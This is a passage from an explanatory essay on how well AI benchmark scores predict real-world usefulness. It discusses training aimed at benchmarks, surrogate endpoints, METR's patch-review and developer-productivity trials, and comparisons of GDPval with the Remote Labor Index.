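Correlation across models can support a forecast for a similar model on a similar task, and the forecast should come with its likely error. Suppose a sixth model scores 70 on the office tasks in the invented table. A straight line fitted to the other five models predicts a score of about 69 on web tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 59 to 79. If we know only that the model scored 70 on algebra, the forecast is similar, 68, but the interval runs from 31 to beyond 100. With so few models, a correlation of 0.83 is nearly useless for predicting an individual score. More models would narrow both intervals, but the forecast from algebra would still typically miss by about 10 points, compared with 3 for office tasks.

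In Zhu's results on real benchmarks, forecasts of economic scores from the average of the other benchmarks typically missed by 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors are roughly normal, a configuration predicted to be exactly average could fall anywhere from about the 18th to the 82nd percentile. Using three factors narrows that range only to the 20th through the 80th. Individual misses can be larger still. On GDPval, Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted from its other benchmark scores.

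An error like this can be estimated only when several other models have been run on both the benchmark and the target task. Converting a model's rank into a success rate also requires those results. A company with its own task could get them by running a handful of models on it, preferably including some from developers whose models it might buy later, since the commonsense study shows how badly forecasts can fail for model families that weren't in the data.

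The new model must also have been developed in much the same way as the others, because training aimed at one benchmark can raise its score without improving anything else. When the target is unlike every benchmark in the comparison, past errors don't show how large the next error will be. Someone who still expects the model with the best general score to do best is relying on the deep explanation, and the existing scores aren't enough to distinguish it from the contingent one.

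## Allowing for training aimed at the benchmark

Forecasts like these come from comparing models with one another, and models with higher scores tend to be better at the target task. But a common ability could be producing both results, so raising a model's score won't necessarily make it better at the task.

Suppose a benchmark score S is the sum of a general ability G and some preparation P that helps only on this benchmark, such as familiarity with its answer format. Performance on the target task, T, depends only on the ability:

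S = G + P  and  T = G

Suppose also that G and P are unrelated and have standard deviations of 10 and 5 points across models. The correlation between S and T is then 0.89, and each extra point of score comes with, on average, 0.8 extra points of target performance.

Now a developer trains one model until its score rises by 10 points. The comparison across models predicts a gain of 8 points on the target. If the training improved only the general ability, the actual gain is 10 points, and if it added only preparation for the benchmark, the actual gain is zero. We can't tell from the correlation which of these happened, because it describes models from before the training.

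### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. A trial that measures deaths can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, which they call a surrogate endpoint.

One well-known failure involved irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. They kept the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed and randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo.

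After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. If the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have left the death rate unchanged. The rate was more than twice as high as with the placebo, so the drugs probably also did harm in some other way.

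A few months before that report, Prentice had proposed a strict test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. The main condition is that the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. For a benchmark, T is performance on the target task, S is the score and Z is whether the model had a certain kind of training. The condition holds if, once we know a model's score, learning whether it had that training does not change our forecast of its performance on the target task. In the example above, one model could score 70 with an ability of 70 and no preparation, and another could score 70 with an ability of 60 and 10 points from preparation.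 The condition fails because the second model is worse at the target task despite having the same score.

A surrogate can meet these conditions for one treatment and fail them for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out. A benchmark score might therefore be a good guide to improvement from building a larger model but a bad guide to improvement from training on similar questions.

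Few surrogates in medicine pass Prentice's test, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Passing also doesn't prove that changing the surrogate changes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore causes that the surrogate and the outcome share. General ability is such a cause for benchmarks, since it affects both the score and performance on other tasks.

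According to Goodhart's law, a correlation between a measure and a goal may break down when people try to raise the measure, because they can raise it without changing whatever made the two rise together. Whether this happens depends on how they raise it. Researchers can test this for language models by training a model for one benchmark and then evaluating it on others.

### Training on SWE-bench solutions

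Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on programming in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They took seven publicly available models whose developers had trained them on records of agents fixing software issues, the task SWE-bench uses. Each started from one of three general Qwen models, so the researchers could compare it with the model it started from.

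For the new tasks, the researchers used the code of Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django accounts for 46 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a model that had become better at working with large codebases should have had an advantage. They removed or damaged 359 methods (short, named pieces of code) and asked models to write a method from a description, finish it from its first half, or find it and repair an error in it. An answer counted as correct if it passed the Django tests that depended on that method. They also used 341 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

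The table shows how many points each model gained or lost relative to its starting point.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
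| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on SWE-bench, but 18 of the 28 changes on the other tasks were losses. Half of the 28 changes were smaller than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance with one attempt at each of about 350 items. Of the 14 larger changes, 11 were losses.

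Training aimed at a benchmark matters to anyone choosing between models. Skywork-SWE scored 15 points higher on SWE-bench than Qwen3-32B, a general model without such training, but 34 points lower on LiveCodeBench. The training had raised Skywork-SWE's SWE-bench score by 31 points and lowered its LiveCodeBench score by about one point.

Some of the losses are weak evidence about programming ability. When asked for a plain method, SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its answer in the tags it had learned to use as an agent, and the test software couldn't read it. Across the three Django tasks, formatting and parsing problems caused 47 percent of the cases in which a model failed where the model it was trained from had succeeded, and mistakes in the code itself caused the rest.

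An experiment in the paper's appendix makes the result less one-sided. The researchers had models do the method-writing task as agents, which had to navigate the files and finish within ten steps.

| Model | Without an agent harness | As an agent, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (starting point) | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (starting point) | 64.1% | 8.6% |
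| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

So the training did carry over to a new task when the models worked as agents. Both starting models could write these methods without a harness but could hardly do it inside one, which suggests that much of the gain on SWE-bench came from learning to operate a harness. That skill is useful to someone who wants an agent, but it isn't general coding ability. Shibaev and colleagues note that with 75 steps SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5 percent, still no better than without a harness. They didn't give its starting model 75 steps, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the two would remain.

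They also trained six versions of two Qwen models, each version on a single Django task. All six improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points, but 13 of 18 results on other tasks were worse. The larger model gained 14.5 points on finishing methods and lost 22.8 on repairing them, even though both tasks used the same codebase.

These models were fairly small and their training recipe was narrow, so the result may not apply to the way leading developers train. Among general models, GPT-5 beat its predecessor GPT-4.1 on all three of the same Django tasks, by 8, 13 and 18 points. We don't know what OpenAI trained either model on, but the progress between them evidently carried over to tasks that the researchers had only just built.

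### When training on one task improves others

In *SWE-RL* (2025), training a model only on software issues improved its other abilities. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that earn a higher reward. The reward was how closely the model's fix matched the real one. They also trained a second version of the model by imitation, on worked examples of code changes mixed with general coding and conversation data.

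| Benchmark | Starting point | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, working out a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, working out its output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval+, short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, first version | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
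| MMLU | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Much of the apparent gain in mathematics came from formatting. The 10.5-point rise on MATH shrinks to 2.8 points when the grader accepts another common way of marking the final answer. The gains of 11 and 14 points on CRUXEval are harder to dismiss, since working out what code does is a different task from fixing it. But training by imitation produced nearly the same gain on one half of CRUXEval, so reinforcement learning may not have been necessary.

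Other experiments have found that training can improve performance even on seemingly unrelated tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small Qwen model that practiced games improved by 21.8 percent on algebra, although it made little progress on the games. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefited from training in other subjects, while logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. Those last three kinds of task are less common in the text that models first learn from, so training in other subjects may help most where a model already has relevant knowledge.

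*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with unseen mathematics, hardly helped with code or science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared many publicly available models with the models they were trained from, and also trained models on single subjects. Both approaches showed large gains on tasks similar to the training tasks and inconsistent gains on others.

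These results may conflict partly because they depend on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B with the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

They propose that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. Suppose a model would solve a new problem by algebra half the time, by trying cases 30 percent of the time and by recalling a similar problem 20 percent of the time. Training favors algebra and trying cases. In the simplest version of the theory, the model drops every other strategy and keeps the favored ones in their old proportions:

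P(works, after) = P(favored and works, before) / P(favored, before)

If trying cases is the only strategy that works on the new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30 to 37.5 percent (0.3 / 0.8). If recall is the only one that works, the chance of choosing it falls from 20 percent to zero. The same training can therefore help with one unfamiliar task and hurt another without teaching the model anything new.

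Real training is less clear-cut, but there is some evidence of this narrowing. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies could be new, or the original model might also have used them if given more attempts.

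None of this shows that benchmark training never helps on other tasks. But someone who claims a gain carries over to them has to test that model on those tasks, because success with another model or another kind of training is weak evidence.

### Giving every model the same training

If models differ in how well their developers prepared them for a benchmark, one solution is to prepare them all equally. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families, including Llama, Qwen and GPT-2, and had at most 14 billion parameters. Before testing a model on a benchmark, the researchers trained it on that benchmark's training questions, which are separate from the test questions. This produced 1,464 trained models, one for each pairing of an original model with a benchmark.

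They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order.

| Measure | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open, a trivia benchmark, with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Share of variance on the first principal component | 70% | 86% |

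On average, two benchmarks ranked about 76 percent of pairs of models in the same order before the equal training and 88 percent after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. In the earlier example, equal training makes P more similar across models, so differences in scores mostly reflect G.

To check whether the extra training had simply made the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the original models predicted the words of texts from 2025, which none of them could have seen. For models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure agreed closely with the later benchmark rankings (τ = 0.78), so the common order existed before the extra training.

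This is some of the best evidence that uneven preparation hides a shared ability. But it comes from smaller, older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, with no agent tasks. The models' ranking carried over from one benchmark to another, but the researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, so the result doesn't show that training for one benchmark improves performance on another.

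The method compares how well models do after training for a task, which Zhang and colleagues call their potential. This comparison is useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents. A company that will use a model as released needs the ordinary score, since better preparation is a real advantage on the tasks it covers. Researchers can't use the method on many leading commercial models, whose developers don't let customers train them freely, or on many newer benchmarks, which have no training questions.

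### Training on nearly everything

Developers could also reduce the problem by training their models on so many kinds of task that few remain unfamiliar. Epoch AI quotes the software engineer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning the distribution of the training data. Epoch AI doubts that this approach has any limit in principle.

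Some evidence suggests this could work. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, training on an even mixture of subjects matched or beat training on one subject at a time, so adding more kinds of task doesn't necessarily make a model worse at the others.

If developers succeed, benchmark scores will be good evidence about most ordinary work, even if each ability needed its own training. Suppose a model succeeds at 95 percent of the kinds of task its developer trained it for and 40 percent of the rest. In a job where 90 percent of the tasks are of the trained kinds, it will succeed 89.5 percent of the time, close to its score of 95 on a benchmark made up entirely of those kinds. If only half the tasks are, it will succeed 67.5 percent of the time.

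Neither the buyer nor the benchmark's makers can usually tell whether a model was trained on the job they have in mind, because developers rarely publish a list of the tasks they trained on. High scores on every benchmark also wouldn't show how the model would do on something no developer had thought of, such as a company's private programming language. And they would be weak evidence that future models will improve at tasks nobody is paying to improve. Epoch AI points out that if abilities are largely separate, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, and broad progress lasts only as long as the investment does.

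### Signs of targeting

Someone who can't see a model's training data can still look for signs that its developer trained it for a benchmark. The most useful sign is a gain on the benchmark that doesn't extend to similar tasks. If a new version of a model gains 30 points on SWE-bench and nothing on other tasks from the same codebases, its developer probably trained it for SWE-bench's format or workflow. This check works best when the other tasks were written after the model's release.

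An unusual profile of scores is a weaker sign of training aimed at a benchmark. A model may score far above what its other results predict, as Claude models tended to do on agent tasks, because its developer focused on that kind of work and made the model good at it. A model that stands out on one agent benchmark but not on similar ones is more suspicious.

Habits from training can also show up where they don't belong. SWE-agent-LM-7B put agent tags around plain code, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC color code unprompted. Such habits show that a model was trained on something similar, but not how much that training raised its score.

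Outsiders can use the method of Zhang and colleagues on models they are able to train. They give two models the same training for a benchmark. If one model led the other before this training and the lead then disappears, it probably came from earlier preparation for the benchmark.

A developer's choice of which results to publish also matters. Shibaev and colleagues note that the announcement of Qwen3-Coder reported results on eight benchmarks, five of them similar to SWE-bench, and summed them up as exceptional performance in coding and agent tasks. Results on five similar benchmarks are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because training for one would probably raise the scores on all five.

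Finding no signs of targeting doesn't rule it out. If a developer trained a model for all the well-known benchmarks at once, the model would score high on all of them, with no odd gaps between its scores, much like a model with strong general ability.

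## Comparing scores with results in use

Whether a developer trained its model for the benchmarks matters much less if software projects accept the model's code, or if patients who consult the model reach the right diagnosis.

A score can predict an outcome like that only if four conditions hold. The benchmark's grader has to accept the same work that people in the field accept. Users have to get as much out of the model as the testers did. The benchmark's mix of tasks has to resemble the real one. Success on those tasks has to lead to the outcome people care about, such as time saved. Any of these conditions can fail, and each failure needs a different fix.

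### Software patches and the people who merge them

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code changes with automated tests, but in a real project a maintainer reads each change (a "patch") and decides whether to merge it. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared the test results with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 of its 500 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

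Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 points below the automated score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 percent, or about 34 percent after the adjustment.

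The 68 percent comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 55 to 80 percent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. There is little doubt that the gap exists, but its size is uncertain.

In this case, the tests were an unreliable grader. Some patches that passed them ignored the project's standards, and others broke other code or didn't fix the problem, so maintainers rejected them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 produced 60, but maintainers accepted hardly more of Opus 4's patches. Much of the improvement consisted of patches that now worked but were badly written.

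METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with the models' patches, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable ones. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Newer models might also do better. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches.

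METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The standard error is 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, and for one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

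The tests were much more reliable when a patch failed. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches across 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19 percent, which is consistent with the faulty tests that OpenAI found in its audit. Still, using the tests to filter out bad patches would rarely discard a good one, but they are a poor guide to what to merge, since maintainers accepted only about 40 percent of the AI patches that passed.

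### Whether developers work faster

Companies pay for AI coding tools mainly because they expect developers to get more done. METR had tested this a year earlier. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The quantity of interest was

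S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24 percent, and after finishing they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. The measured time was 19 percent longer with AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40 percent.

By METR's account, the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. A simple calculation shows how such a model can still slow someone down. Suppose a task takes t minutes by hand. Trying the AI first costs c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. With probability q the result is usable and needs r more minutes of work, and otherwise the developer starts again. The expected time is

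c + qr + (1 − q)t

If t is 120, c is 40, r is 30 and q is 0.4, the expected time is 124 minutes, slightly longer than without AI. If q rises to 0.8, the expected time falls to 88 minutes. The numbers are invented, but they show that the saving depends on how long checking takes and how fast the developer is without help, neither of which appears in a benchmark score.

The trial's task mix and outcome differed from the benchmark's. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers already knew them well, which left less time for the AI to save. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn against applying the result to other developers or later models.

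Other experiments had found large gains. Becker and colleagues cite two in which AI made developers 56 and 21 percent faster, but on artificial exercises, one of which was to write a very basic web server. Studies in real workplaces found 14 to 51 percent more output, measured by things like lines of code and submitted changes, which can increase without more work getting done.

METR (2026) tried to update its result with newer tools, starting in August 2025.

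| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR doesn't trust the estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks in the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

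These choices removed the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. METR is fairly confident that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The 19 percent slowdown was measured with tools that developers have since replaced, so applying it to current models is extrapolation.

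### Patients asking for advice

Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested what happens when members of the public rely on a model for medical advice. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios describing someone's symptoms and asked what the condition might be and what the person should do. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use.

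Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than the group without them. The models had the knowledge, so the problem was in how people used them. People left out important symptoms, and when a model offered several possibilities, they often couldn't tell which to believe.

The 95 percent is not a good forecast of what patients will achieve, because a benchmark that supplies the whole case history doesn't test how well a model gets that history from a patient. This holds even though the participants were not ill themselves and the models are now old. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, and a newer model might ask better questions.

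### Beginners in a laboratory

Models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, including tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. These scores raised concern that a model could teach beginners laboratory skills that they could misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks.

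The main outcome was whether participants completed a sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) did so. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The models' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is too imprecise for a developer to rule out dangerous help.

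People with models did better on other measures in the trial. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The models probably gave a modest benefit, much smaller than scores above expert level might suggest.

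Users were again part of the problem, because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Yet people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The mix of tasks also differed, because written questions don't test manual skill. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, which more practice with prompts would not fully fix.

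Hong and colleagues can't separate these causes. They suggest that the benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to beginners, and that the trial may understate what more practiced users could do. They also caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since both models and users' skill with them are improving.

Participants in both this trial and METR's were poor judges of AI's effect on their work. The developers in METR's trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In the laboratory trial, people with models grew less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping, while people without them grew more convinced that they were missing out.

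### Two measures of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, and in February 2026 their top scores were 70 points apart. Brand and Burnham (2026) describe how the two benchmarks differ in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts from 44 occupations | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients |
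| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets and other office documents | Designs, 3D models, animation and audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Both scores give the share of tasks on which human experts judged the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. GDPval's 74 percent consists of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. The choice of grader therefore can't explain much of the gap. Most of it probably comes from the mix of tasks. Models are better at text than at images, sound and 3D shapes, which are common in the Remote Labor Index because its makers chose projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening.

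The harness made some difference too. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. Claude Opus 4.5 later had more time and more of that software, but it still scored only about 4 percent.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of the projects to a professional standard in July 2026, up from 2.5 percent for the best system at launch. The latest Scale Labs leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent (51 of 240 projects), GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent (50) and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92 percent (43). The top two are one project apart, which is too small a difference to show that either is better.

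Part of the rise comes from better harnesses. In the July tests, models had up to 24 hours per project and access to over 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. People who use these models can use similar tools, so they can get the same kind of improvement, but not all of it is progress in the models themselves.

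In February, the 74 percent would have been a very bad forecast for a video studio, and the 4 percent would have been equally bad for an office that writes reports. Neither score measures performance across all remote work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* covers projects from 23 freelance fields but leaves out most office jobs. On both benchmarks, a model gets complete instructions and delivers one finished result, whereas most employees have to find out what is wanted and coordinate with colleagues. Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on these benchmarks, mostly by helping with isolated tasks.

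Models' rankings carried over from one benchmark to another better than their scores did. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Remote Labor Index in February, and also on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, where it scored 30 percent. It was well ahead of GPT-5.2 in a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. A buyer who picked the top model on any one of these benchmarks would have got one that did well on the others, but would have had little idea how often it would succeed.

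Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on the same tasks. In its version, an AI judge compares models with each other, and no human work is included. The ratings can therefore show which models are ahead, but they can't fill in the missing level or be compared with the 74 percent.

### An automated judge that ranked models well

Paying experts to judge hundreds of projects is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could predict their verdicts. The judge opened each piece of work in the appropriate software, inspected it as a client might and rated it. The researchers set the pass mark using four earlier systems, so that the judge accepted about the same share of work as people had, 3.3 percent. They then tested the judge on two newer models that they had not used to set the mark.

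| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked both newer models well above the earlier ones, as people had, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Someone who wanted to know which models had improved could have relied on the judge instead of people and saved a great deal of money. However, this evidence comes from only a handful of models.

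The judge's acceptance rate was two to three times too high as a forecast of how much work clients would accept. Its errors also varied with the models it was judging. For the earlier systems, it accepted at most about 3 percent of the work that people rejected, since it accepted only about 3 percent of all the work. For the two newer models, it accepted at least 11 or 12 percent of the rejected work, even assuming it also accepted all the work people accepted.

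This is probably because the newer models' failures look better. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. The judge often misses such flaws, which a person would notice on opening the 3D file, because it has the same trouble operating 3D software as the models it grades.

Any conversion from scores to outcomes that was measured on one model may not hold for another. A company might find that its staff accept 40 percent of the patches that pass its tests, and use that figure to forecast next year's model's results. The forecast holds only if next year's passing patches are as good as this year's, and METR found that GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Claude models of its time. The company would have to check a new sample of patches for each new model.

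### The case for measuring usefulness directly

If scores predict outcomes this unevenly, one response is to measure the outcomes themselves. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues for this, based on 28 cases in which systems with good test results disappointed in use. It describes three recurring faults: evaluators use something easy to measure in place of quality, mistake good performance with AI help for lasting skill, and report averages that hide failures for particular groups of people.

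The second fault doesn't come up in the trials above, which measured people while they had the tools. A student may finish more exercises with a model and remember less a month later. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore want evaluators to measure what people can do after using AI, including without it. They define utility as a change in a person's capability:

U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of measurements for a particular person, goal and setting, such as how good the person's decisions are and how much they remember. "Before" can mean the person's starting point or what they could do at the same moment without the system.

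The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In the laboratory trial, 5.2 percent of the people with models had completed the main tasks after eight weeks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, so the models showed no benefit on this outcome. Hardly anyone could have completed the tasks at the start, so comparing the results only with that starting point would have made the models look slightly useful.

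The 28 cases are good evidence that such failures happen in many fields. They can't show how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj collected failures rather than sampling all the systems in use. Several of the cases also don't involve generative AI. The main hospital example, which isn't a language model, is a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67 percent of sepsis cases despite good results in its developer's own checks.

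They accept that benchmarks are useful for quick, low-stakes comparisons, and call a good score necessary but not sufficient evidence of utility. "Necessary" is too strong, because models that could complete only 4 percent of freelance projects on their own could still help a freelancer with parts of many more.

The obvious objection to these trials is that they are expensive and slow. The laboratory trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of developers' work, or about $74,000 in pay at $150 an hour, not counting the researchers' time. Two new models came out while the laboratory trial was running. It ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February.

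Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the harm from a bad system can cost far more than a trial. This is persuasive for a hospital but less so for a company choosing software to summarize its meetings. They also propose cheaper substitutes, such as AI programs that imitate particular kinds of user, which researchers would first check against data from real use. They accept that simulated users may miss the same problems as the system under test, and they would not approve a product on simulation alone. But checking against past data may not be enough. The AI judge's pass mark, for example, suited four earlier systems and then failed on the next two.

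A trial in use also covers only a sample of people, tasks and tools. Becker and colleagues measured experts working on code they knew well, so their result is weak evidence about a new employee reading that code for the first time. Applying the result to that employee is an extrapolation inference, as is predicting results in use from a benchmark score.

An organization can often avoid that inference by running a small trial on its own work. It can use benchmarks to choose two or three candidates and then have its staff try each on 50 ordinary tasks. If 30 of a model's results are acceptable, its success rate is probably between about 46 and 74 percent. That range is wide, but it is based on the organization's own users, tasks and standards, and the trial takes only a few days, so it can be repeated when the next model comes out.

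## Extending a score to longer and harder tasks

A company can try a model on 50 ordinary tasks in a few days, but not on 50 projects that would each take an employee a month. Benchmark makers have this problem too, because long tasks are expensive to write and grade, and to have people complete for timing. People therefore estimate how a model would handle such projects by extrapolating from shorter tasks, most often using METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a task length.

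### How METR calculates a time horizon

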